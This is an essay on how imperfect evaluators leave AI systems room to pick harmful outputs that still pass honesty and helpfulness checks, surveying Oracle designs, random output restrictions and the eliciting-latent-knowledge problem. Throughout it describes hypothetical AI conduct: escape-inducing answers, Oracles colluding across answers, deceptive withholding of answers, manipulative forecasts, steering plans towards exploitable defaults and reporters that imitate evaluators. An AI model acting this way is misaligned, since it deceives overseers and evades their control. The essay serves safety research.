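# Evaluator limits and the outputs that honesty and helpfulness criteria leave open

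## What honesty and helpfulness criteria restrict, and where the evaluator comes in

Developers of AI assistants commonly require that the answers, programs and plans these systems produce be honest and helpful. These requirements improve the product, and some researchers think they also make it safer, because a system that can act only through its outputs can steer events only by choosing one output over another. If every output must be honest and helpful, the system has few to choose from and little room to pursue any other aim.

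The reasoning is easiest to follow for a system that only answers questions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call an Oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume, pessimistically, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the Oracle from confinement, and that release brings it the highest reward, so it gives that answer. Confining the Oracle does not prevent this, because the answer itself leads people to release it. Removing the dangerous answer from the possible outputs does help, and one of their two designs does this by restricting the Oracle to a fixed list of answers. A rule that outputs be honest and helpful is a looser attempt to do the same, since it excludes answers by description instead of listing the allowed ones.

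At its strictest, an honesty criterion leaves a system no choice of output. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that takes a question and returns a probability. Training pushes that probability towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a fixed body of data and a fixed set of starting assumptions. Each question has only one posterior, so a system that reports it cannot choose its answer to favour one outcome over another, even if it can foresee how people will react. An ordinary assistant asked for a business plan, by contrast, could write many different plans that are all honest and useful.

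The main objection is that people may be unable to enforce these criteria. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system more capable than its overseers searches options they never consider, and that people cannot tell from its output whether the consequences will be good. Such a system could also choose its visible outputs to deceive them. If that is right, a rule permitting only honest and helpful outputs excludes only those that somebody can recognise as dishonest or unhelpful.

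### Outputs that are honest and outputs that pass

For a single request, the output set contains every answer, text, program or plan that the system could produce. It is best to count only coherent outputs, since anyone can reject gibberish and counting it would make every evaluator look better. The honest and helpful set is the part of the output set that really is honest and serves the request. The evaluator is the person, group or program that decides whether an output meets the criteria, and the passing set contains whatever the evaluator accepts, rightly or wrongly. The developer wants the system to choose from the honest and helpful set, but the system can choose anything in the passing set.

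The effective size of the passing set is the number of outputs in it. It is convenient to express this number in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. A choice among 1,024 outputs is 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the options. The measure is crude and tends to overstate how much real room a system has, because it counts two essays that differ by a comma as two outputs, although the comma seldom matters. It is still good enough to compare evaluators.

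*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthful systems, which state only what is true, from honest systems, which state only what they believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms formally for questions about the value of a variable Y. The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if no other value is more probable according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system has observed. A badly informed system can therefore be honest and wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones once it is capable enough and has enough information to guess Y correctly.

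Other authors use the word "honesty" differently. According to *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025), a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues often equated honesty with giving accurate information, while later work has added candour about what a system does not know. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to catch models lying, measures honesty and accuracy separately. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the ground truth (the correct answer, established independently).

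An evaluator needs to know the facts to judge whether a system is truthful, and what the system believes to judge whether it is honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can read a model's beliefs from its internals only in some cases; in the others, honesty is "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues prefer to judge truthfulness partly for this reason. They also worry that a system rewarded for saying something false, and checked only for honesty, has an incentive to start believing the falsehood. Their proposed standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary AI systems should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. But truthfulness is also difficult to judge on hard questions. Evans and colleagues compare a human judging a far more capable system to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim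 that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

Helpfulness is a separate requirement from honesty, and the two can conflict. *Position* (2026), a position paper on what AI systems should aim at, treats solving the user's actual problem as the objective and honesty as a constraint on how the system may pursue it. It warns that an evaluator who grades only by results cannot distinguish an honest, competent answer from a beneficial lie. When candour would lead to worse results, it allows the system to adjust framing, emphasis and the order of information, but never to fabricate. A perfectly honest system therefore still decides what to stress and what to mention first, so many outputs are usually both honest and helpful, and even a perfect evaluator leaves all of them open.

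### What a pass is worth

Let N be the number of outputs in the output set and H the number that are honest and helpful. The evaluator accepts an honest and helpful output with probability a. It accepts a failing output with probability b, the false-pass rate. The expected size of the passing set is then

aH + b(N − H).

Suppose H of N possible outputs are honest and helpful, and an evaluator accepts a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest. The odds that a randomly picked output is honest and helpful are H to N − H. Among accepted outputs, the odds are aH to b(N − H), so they are a/b times higher. For example, an evaluator that accepts every good output and one in a hundred bad ones multiplies the odds by 100.

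When b equals a, the multiplier is 1 and the verdict carries no information. Outputs can be "effectively unconstrained" in exactly this sense. The evaluator may still reject many outputs, such as seven in ten when a and b are both 30%, but its rejections are unrelated to honesty or helpfulness. If b is larger than a, as could happen with a judge who likes flattery, a pass is evidence that the output is not honest or helpful.

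An invented example illustrates how demanding this is. Let N be 2^20 (about a million outputs), let H be 2^10 (1,024), and let the evaluator accept every honest and helpful output, so a = 1.

| False-pass rate b | Expected passing set | Effective size | Share honest and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 1,130 | 10.1 bits | 91% |
| 1% | about 11,500 | 13.5 bits | 9% |
| 50% | about 525,000 | 19 bits | 0.2% |

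Here, failing outputs initially outnumber honest and helpful ones by 1,023 to 1. Even if the evaluator wrongly passes only one in a hundred failing outputs, fewer than one in ten of the outputs that pass are honest and helpful. For half of them to be, the false-pass rate would have to be about 0.1%.

The same arithmetic implies that an evaluator with a given false-pass rate restricts long outputs proportionally less than short ones. When most of the outputs it passes fail the criteria, a false-pass rate of b removes roughly log2(1/b) bits from the system's choice, whatever the size of the output set. A rate of 1% removes 6.6 bits and a rate of 50% removes one. Losing 6.6 bits is a real restriction when the system has 20 bits of choice, but a small one for a long report or a large program, which may offer thousands.

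The last column of the table describes a random pick, but a capable system need not pick at random. An optimiser is a system that searches its options for the one that scores best on some objective. If its objective differs from the request, it takes whichever passing output best suits that objective, even if 91% of the other passing outputs are fine. Suppose that 1,000 of the failing outputs would serve its objective, and that the evaluator's mistakes fall on them independently. With b at 0.01%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. With b at 1%, it is nearly certain that at least one does. An optimiser that can predict the evaluator's mistakes does better still, since it can compose outputs of the kind the evaluator wrongly passes. The false-pass rate on the outputs it submits may then be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary outputs.

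Averages would matter again if nothing in the system selected for harmful outputs, and Bengio and colleagues try to design such a system. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error. The other is the factor by which training could increase that share. They expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and they expect the factor to be small because their training never rewards a predictor for its answers' effects on the world. They argue for both expectations but have not yet measured either quantity. A central part of the design, the step that sorts raw text into facts and mere claims, exists only as a list of requirements. The bound also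 does not cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse.

MIRI and Bengio and colleagues also disagree about how likely it is that something will search the passing set. MIRI holds that developers using current training methods have no known way to give a system a particular inner property, or to verify that it is there. If so, developers can't be sure that a system has no aims of its own, and the safe assumption is that something will search the passing set. Bengio and colleagues think that the right kind of training makes such a search very unlikely. The false-pass rate matters on either view, but a given rate is much more alarming on MIRI's.

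### The same evaluator with a stronger system

An output is checkable if the evaluator's verdict depends reliably on whether the output meets the criteria. An output can be uncheckable because the evaluator lacks data or skill, and Friedl and colleagues give an example of missing skill. A drone streams its camera feed and laser range measurements to a human operator. More access would not help the operator, who already receives everything the drone receives but cannot interpret the laser data. The drone may therefore have much better estimates of the shape and distance of the objects in view.

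The false-pass rate for a whole set of outputs is an average over the checkable and the uncheckable ones, so it can rise when the uncheckable share grows, even if the evaluator stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluator wrongly accepts 5% of the failing outputs it can check and 90% of those it cannot. If 10% of the failing outputs are uncheckable, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%. If a more capable system raises the uncheckable share to 60%, the rate becomes 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 90% = 56%. In the million-output example above, that is an increase from about 17.1 to 19.2 bits out of a possible 20.

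Whether real systems shift the mix in this way is an empirical question. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) assumes that evaluation coverage stays the same or shrinks as a system grows more capable. It argues that more capable systems produce longer and more intricate outputs, while the evaluator's signal stays the same size and so captures less of each one. This can happen without the system misleading anybody, but it depends on the evaluator not improving, and evaluators sometimes do. Friedl and colleagues note that astronomers had to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until 1846, when Johann Galle observed it directly with a good enough telescope.

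*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late-2025 essay that its author adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepts that people overseeing a system smarter than themselves have no reliable way to get ground truth, but reports that this problem had hardly arrived. People could still work out what the models of the time were doing by reading the transcripts, and where they wanted help from another AI, it was because the material was so long. An uncheckable share of 60% should therefore be read as a possible future level. The share is likely to differ a good deal between kinds of work, so a single figure for "AI output" would mean little.

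### Accept, reject or guess

Faced with an output that it cannot check, an evaluator can accept it, reject it or guess.

Accepting outputs the evaluator can't check doesn't reduce helpfulness, because every honest and helpful output remains available. But it leaves honesty unenforced for all the outputs that can't be checked. For those outputs, a and b are both 1, so a pass is no evidence of honesty.

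Rejecting uncheckable outputs has the opposite effect. No uncheckable falsehood gets through, and with 60% of outputs uncheckable, the overall false-pass rate in the example falls from 56% to 2%. But if good outputs are uncheckable as often as bad ones, the evaluator also rejects 60% of the honest and helpful outputs, probably including many of the answers people would want a more capable system for. Evans and colleagues similarly point out that readers who cannot tell truths from falsehoods can disbelieve the falsehoods only by disbelieving the truths as well. MIRI's essay goes further and claims that an AI whose plan people could fully understand before carrying it out would be much weaker than humans in that domain. This looks too strong as a general claim about outputs, since some, such as formal mathematical proofs, are hard to find but easy to check. It is more plausible for plans that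 unfold in the world.

An evaluator can also reject answers more selectively. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm from releasing it exceeds the risk from staying silent by more than a set margin. This rule would still release many answers that nobody can verify. The predictor itself estimates the harm, so the rule is only as trustworthy as the predictor. Staying silent doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because an evaluator who cannot check an answer usually also cannot check whether "I don't know" is sincere.

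Guessing is probably the most common response in practice, because people paid to rate outputs have to enter some verdict. Friedl and colleagues model it by having the evaluator reward whichever answer matches its own best guess. How informative a pass is then depends on how accurate the guesses are, and guessing by coin toss makes a and b equal again. Guessing weakens honesty because false answers pass when they agree with what the evaluator already thinks. It also reduces helpfulness because the evaluator rejects true answers on questions where the system is right and its own guess is wrong.

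### Training on the evaluator's verdicts

So far the evaluator has filtered finished outputs. In practice, developers also use its verdicts to shape the system, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two outputs they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences and express them as a score. Training then adjusts the assistant over many rounds so that its outputs score higher. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the honesty and helpfulness that developers want, and it can only be as good as the human judgements the reward model learned from.

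This step introduces an optimiser even if the system has no aim of its own, because the training procedure itself searches for outputs that pass. Bengio and colleagues object to the method because it rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator's preferences. The evaluator's mistakes matter more here than they would in a filter, because they are not random. MIRI stresses in its essay that human raters err in regular, predictable ways, so the best possible predictor of their ratings must also predict their errors. Friedl and colleagues have a similar theorem. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, then every system that performs optimally under that training, in whatever circumstances it meets, gives the answers the evaluator would believe instead of the system's own. Real systems are not optimal in this sense, so the theorem shows the direction in which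 training influences a model, but not how strongly it influences any particular one. Experimenters have also measured how often human judges wrongly accept the outputs of systems trained this way.

Developers can limit the damage by penalising the system for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, stopping after a set number of updates, or forbidding a known trick. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality may begin to fall while the proxy reward is still rising, so a developer who waits for the score to level off may stop too late. A sound stopping rule needs evidence about quality from a source that the training has not been optimising against. When outputs can be checked, developers can get this evidence by holding back some cases with known answers, but otherwise it would have to come from a better evaluator than the one who supplied the feedback.

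## Question-answering systems limited to a fixed list of answers

A developer who doubts the evaluator can limit the system to a few possible answers. People can then inspect all of them beforehand, and a simple program can block any other output without interpreting its content.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle model, the danger is the escape output, e, which gets the Oracle released and earns it the maximum reward. Their low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list, L, that excludes e. Escaping would still earn it more reward, but it cannot give the output that would release it.

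The simplest list is "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word alone could persuade anyone to release the Oracle. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release it, and allowing only shorter messages. They give no method for estimating K, so a cautious developer would have to use a low estimate.

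Short answers can still be useful because the list specifies part of the question. If L names 32 companies, and the reward depends on how well the chosen company's shares do over the following week, a 5-bit answer is a stock tip. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe how to ask a question when there is no obvious standard for scoring the answer. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, a funder pays for the Oracle's choice and for another project drawn at random, then rewards the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison can be entirely subjective. A poor judge would make the Oracle's advice worse, but the judge's mistakes could not put the escape output back on the list.

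### Safe answers that combine into an unsafe one

The low-bandwidth design only works if the reward is episodic, meaning that the Oracle gains nothing from what happens after the current question is settled. Suppose instead that an Oracle maximises its total reward over 200 questions, with 5 bits per answer. Together, its answers carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text. The Oracle could give up some reward on the early questions to spell out a message that gets it released, using only approved answers.

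Using several Oracles can cause the same problem. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each Oracle picks from a safe list L of 32 messages, but people read the two messages together as a pair from L × L, and nobody has checked the 1,024 pairs. If one of those pairs would lead people to release both Oracles, each Oracle does best by supplying its half.

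The remedy is to verify the first half of the answer, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before asking the second, so that the first has nothing to gain from the combined message. This is possible only if somebody can tell whether the first half is right without seeing the other. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time. The evaluator's limits still matter when people want longer answers.

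### Answers that make themselves true

People who act on a low-bandwidth Oracle's answer can change what the right answer is. If the Oracle names a company and investors then buy its shares, the price rises because of the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the Oracle had given no answer. The worst questions, in their view, are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely, because the answer then determines the outcome.

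Honesty does not always settle which answer the Oracle should give in such cases. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Publishing a 10% forecast makes the chance of a run 10%, a 60% forecast makes it 60%, and a 90% forecast makes it 90%. All three forecasts are honest once published, but they have very different consequences for the bank.

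Scoring the forecasts for accuracy doesn't help much. Forecasters are often rewarded by a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's real belief earns the highest expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Under one such rule, the quadratic score, the 10% forecast, which leaves the bank fairly safe, and the 90% forecast, which probably ruins it, have the same expected score of 0.82. The 60% forecast has an expected score of only 0.52, because the rule favours confident forecasts that turn out to be accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues add that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

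### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, removes the reward for influencing people. For each question there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome, measures how close the answer came and rewards the Oracle accordingly. Without an erasure, the Oracle receives zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

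R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the Oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)², and I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The Oracle gives the same answer whether or not the answer will be erased, but it earns a reward only when the answer is erased before anyone reads it. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the prediction. The escape output earns nothing, because it works only if someone reads it, and the reward is then zero. For the same reason, the Oracle gains nothing from self-fulfilling answers. This design needs no fixed list of answers, so the answers can be long.

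Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual Oracle design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erasure cases, where nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit. When the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network was predicting profits in a world where nobody saw its answer, so its error fell to zero in the erasure cases but not in the others. Readers of a counterfactual Oracle therefore have to work out how the world will react to its answer.

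The more serious limitation is on the kind of question people can ask. The Oracle learns only from erasures, and because nobody may read the answer during an erasure, an automatic process has to score it against a later measurement. This works for predicting a share price in three months' time. It works for predicting whether a medical treatment is effective only if people actually run the trial when an erasure happens and let the system record the result. It does not work for a question such as "Is this a wise policy?" unless somebody first replaces it with a measurable one. The design therefore removes the need for a human evaluator only on questions where automatic scoring is already good enough.

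People also have to accept that an answer will occasionally be lost. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, the first Oracle can anticipate this, and its prediction may then describe a world in which people read the second Oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) repeats this warning and rebuilds the design around an imagined world where people always see a blank screen.

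Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes a different remedy, in which people ask for a forecast for each action they might take and then choose an action. A single forecaster can raise its score by misleading them. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, people choose the first action, and the forecaster's expected score under a logarithmic rule is about −0.69. If it claims the first action has only a 20% chance, people choose the second, which is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to about −0.56. Hudson instead scores two or more forecasters against each other. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering people towards a predictable action, because this helps its rivals just as much. Hudson proves that people end up choosing the action they prefer, assuming that all the forecasters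 know the true probabilities, and reports that the method worked in a toy environment. The method still needs an outcome that somebody can observe and score.

### Keeping one output in a billion at random

A list that people have to inspect will always be short. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) tries to keep the mechanical safeguard while allowing long outputs such as designs and programs. He imagines people giving an objective to an untrustworthy optimiser, which might choose among good enough outputs to serve its own objective.

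Let S be the number of satisfactory outputs and D the number of those that are dangerous because they also serve the other objective. Fischer assumes that D is far smaller than S, reasoning that an output that achieves a difficult second purpose must be rare. People then pick a number m and a random hash function, a rule that turns any text into an arbitrary-looking number from 0 to m − 1. They accept only outputs whose number is 0. About one output in m qualifies, whatever its content, and anyone can check an output by computing its hash.

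On average, S/m satisfactory outputs and D/m dangerous ones survive. The chance that any dangerous output survives is at most D/m, and the chance that no satisfactory output survives is less than m/S. The method therefore needs D to be much smaller than m, and m to be smaller than S. If, for example, S is 10^12, D is 10^3 and m is 10^9, about 1,000 satisfactory outputs remain, and the expected number of dangerous ones is one millionth. However well the optimiser searches, there is almost certainly no dangerous satisfactory output for it to find.

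This calculation assumes that people can recognise a satisfactory output. Fischer makes that assumption to separate the problem of an untrustworthy optimiser from that of a badly specified objective. But the same arithmetic also applies when the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose that, besides the 10^12 satisfactory outputs, there are 10^15 unsatisfactory ones that the evaluator accepts.

| Outputs the evaluator accepts | Before the restriction | m = 10^9 | m = 10^12 |
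|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 10^12 | about 1,000 | about 1 |
| Dangerous, among the satisfactory | 10^3 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Wrongly accepted | 10^15 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |

When m is 10^9, the passing set shrinks from about 50 bits to 20. But the restriction removes good and bad outputs in equal proportion, so wrongly accepted outputs still outnumber satisfactory ones by 1,000 to 1. If m were raised until only one wrongly accepted output was likely to remain, the expected number of satisfactory outputs would be 0.001.

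The safety guarantee is also weaker if some of the evaluator's mistakes are dangerous. Even if only one in a million of the wrongly accepted outputs is dangerous, there are 10^9 dangerous outputs, and about one remains when m is 10^9. The guarantee holds only if dangerous outputs are rare among everything the evaluator accepts, including its mistakes.

Nobody can count S or D directly, so choosing m is difficult even with a perfect evaluator. Fischer suggests estimating S from similar problems that people have already solved. If the optimiser returns nothing, people will be tempted to lower m and ask again. Fischer warns that a deceptive optimiser could withhold good answers until m is low enough to let a dangerous one through. He suggests comparing several optimisers to catch this, though it would fail if they all withheld answers in the same way. The optimiser can also choose whether to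 answer, which gives it up to one bit of influence per question. The post presents the method as a last resort for a system that people would do better not to build.

### Dangerous omissions and well-placed choices

In the comments under *How to safely use an optimizer*, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, disputes the assumption that dangerous outputs are rare. A plan can be dangerous because of what it leaves out, and most plans leave out most precautions. Gwern imagines people asking an Oracle dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer. They read every version closely and inspect the Oracle's internals, but find no hostile intention because there is none. They carry out the plan, which stores data in databases that still have their default passwords. Within hours, strangers have copied the Oracle and removed its safety training.

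A random restriction does not protect against this. If half of the 10^12 satisfactory plans omit the passwords, about half of the 1,000 that remain will too, and changing m does not affect that proportion.

Fischer replies that excluding deliberate harm would be extremely useful, because people would have to defend themselves only against accidents and other people, not a superintelligent adversary. He thinks the leak in Gwern's story would be easy to prevent by keeping the Oracle's machine off the internet and carrying out the plan on another machine. He accepts that people should use the method only for modest goals, where few of the satisfactory outputs would lead to the Oracle's release as a side effect. Gwern is unconvinced that people would be so careful, since they have already connected language models to the internet.

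Gwern also objects that even one bit of choice can matter if it settles an important detail. Suppose the plan could use either of two respectable databases, MongoDB or PostgreSQL, and MongoDB users are more likely to leave the default password unchanged. An Oracle that would benefit from a leak only has to choose MongoDB every time, and it can defend the choice with true statements about MongoDB's advantages.

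Another commenter answered that when a restriction leaves two outputs, the Oracle can only pick between two complete plans, drawn more or less at random, and can't choose any one detail it likes. Fischer agreed. The point is correct, but it only partly answers the objection. If half of all satisfactory plans use MongoDB, the chance that at least one of two random survivors does is 75%, compared with 50% for a single random plan. With 1,000 survivors it is practically certain. The restriction reliably removes only features that far fewer than m satisfactory outputs share. That should include Fischer's best example, a hidden backdoor in a program that works only in combination with an obscure compiler bug, because few correct programs would contain it. The restriction doesn't cover ordinary weaknesses that a system could exploit by choosing a common option.

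### Rules that a program can enforce

A fixed list and a random restriction are easy to enforce, whatever their other weaknesses. A program compares the output with the list or computes the output's hash. The result is correct even if the system that produced the output is far more capable than anyone checking it, because the system cannot make a forbidden string match an allowed one.

These designs still need human judgement, but at other points. Somebody has to decide that every entry in L is safe, which people can do in advance and without hurry for 32 entries. Fischer's method also needs a test of whether an output is satisfactory, and the random restriction cannot correct that test's mistakes. "Honest and helpful" has no mechanical equivalent, since somebody has to judge the content of each output. People accept this weakness because they want essays, programs and advice, which take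 far more than 5 bits.

### Choosing among true answers

Even a perfect evaluator can leave a system many true answers to choose from. Six facts can be listed in 720 orders, so the choice of order alone provides about 9.5 bits, nearly twice the 5-bit total of Armstrong and O'Rourke's Oracle.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured how language models use this freedom. They wrote 160 scenarios in which somebody faces a decision, such as whether to join a health insurance plan, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each of 12 model configurations summarised each scenario's six facts twice, once with instructions to give neutral decision support and once with an assigned role and an institution's goal, such as increasing enrolment.

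The models rarely dropped a fact. When given a goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones, compared with over 99% of both under neutral instructions. But the goal changed how they presented the facts. Favourable facts moved ahead of adverse ones in all 12 configurations, significantly so in 11, and the wording shifted towards the goal in all 12. One summary described an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". A check that every fact was present and correct would have missed most of these changes.

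Giannouris and colleagues also asked two annotators to compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. For the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, 56% of their judgements picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the facts justified. For the 25 lowest-scoring pairs, 14% did. The measure therefore tracks something that readers notice when they can see all six facts, though a real recipient usually could not see them all. The experiment does not test whether models have aims of their own, because the researchers supplied the goals. Some summaries also added claims that were not among the facts, so not all of the distortion came from how true statements were arranged.

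A truthfulness requirement can nevertheless take away much of a system's power to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, in a separate sample of participants, belief rose by 4.55 points. Under the same requirement, arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as without it. The instruction worked because the model could largely tell which of its claims were true and followed the instruction without anybody checking each claim. An automated fact-checker still rated 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracy theories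 as false, down from 22.8%, so selective use of true claims can't explain all of the remaining 4.55 points.

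## Training a system to report what it knows: the SmartVault problem

A system often has information that its evaluator lacks. If developers could train it to share that information whenever asked, people could check many otherwise uncheckable outputs by questioning the system about them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to train a system to do this. The problem is now widely known as ELK, after the initials of the report's title.

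In the SmartVault example, a building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI contains a predictor, which uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

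Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted videos look the same, so people rate them equally. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people always having more sensors than their AI can fool.

The predictor must have the missing information in some form, because it could not correctly predict what a tampered camera will show unless something in its computation reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knowledge", so they concentrate on clear cases. In these cases, the question concerns a concrete fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the predictor's accuracy depends on a part of its computation that tracks this fact.

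### Two reporters with the same score

To get at this information, developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train it on cases that people can label with confidence, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault, so any theft or tampering is obvious. They would hope that the reporter also answers honestly about cases nobody can label.

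In an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano supports this hope by arguing that there may be a simple way to translate the AI's model of the world into language, and that training may find it. He worries that predicting what a person would answer is also natural to learn, especially for an AI whose task already involves predicting people.

The ELK report turns these two possibilities into two reporters. The direct translator looks up the relevant facts in the predictor's internal state and expresses them in human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator looks only at the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Another of Christiano's posts, *answering questions honestly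 given world model mismatches*, defines the answer that an idealised person would give:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible state of the world, and O(s) is what the person would observe in that state. The person works out how probable each state is, given the observations, and answers accordingly. The predictor's internal state does not appear in the formula, so a reporter that computes the formula gives the same answer about any two situations that look the same to the person.

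The table compares answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the camera feed and takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training rewards the reporter for matching people's labels. In the first two situations, both reporters match every label, so any score computed from answers and labels is the same for both. More labels of the same kind cannot break this tie, because each is a person's judgement of the visible evidence, which is what the human simulator computes. If developers include the third situation, the human simulator scores higher because it matches the person's wrong label.

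Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour one equally capable system over another, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. In their example, a model is trained on an engineer's labels for whether code is correct, and every label is accurate. The model could learn to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the two would differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

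### Giving people better evidence

ARC tests ideas on paper. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another looks for a conceivable situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to rule out the strategy. ARC also wants a method that can compete with training the AI without a reporter, so a strategy fails if it needs much more computation than that.

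One strategy is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. An observer may never consider that weakness, but the operator can label the case correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer loses points. However, a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks for all 100. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

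AI assistants might teach people the missing physics through methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if these methods work as well as anyone could hope, people with good assistants could still know less than a predictor trained with the same amount of compute. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, may produce some knowledge with far less compute than anything resembling science would need. For example, training a network to explain why a protein folds as it does may take much more compute than training one only to predict the fold. A reporter could then simulate the better-informed people.

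A more speculative strategy is to search directly, without doing science, for the changes to people's picture of the world that would best predict the video. The best picture might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond". People could then predict the video very well but would have no obvious way to answer questions about the diamond.

Better evidence is still useful because it makes more outputs checkable, which reduces the number of situations in which the simulator and the translator disagree. It can't guarantee honesty in the situations that remain.

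### Penalising the human simulator

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers could also penalise a reporter for how it works. Christiano explored this in a 2021 post about teaching a model to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers. He wanted to remove training's bias towards predicting people by offsetting the extra complexity of honest answering. Honest answers to the training questions narrow down the possible models of people, so the system needs less information to specify the right one. A more complex labelling process would then make training favour honesty. A collaborator's follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some of them.

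The ELK report considers simpler penalties, beginning with one on the reporter's complexity. This is meant to favour a translator, which only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor, over a human simulator, which has to contain a person's whole model of the world. But the translator's complexity depends on the predictor. If the predictor models the world as atoms, the rule for finding "a person in the room" among them may be longer than a description of how people think. The translator can keep growing as predictors become more sophisticated, while the simulator stays the same size.

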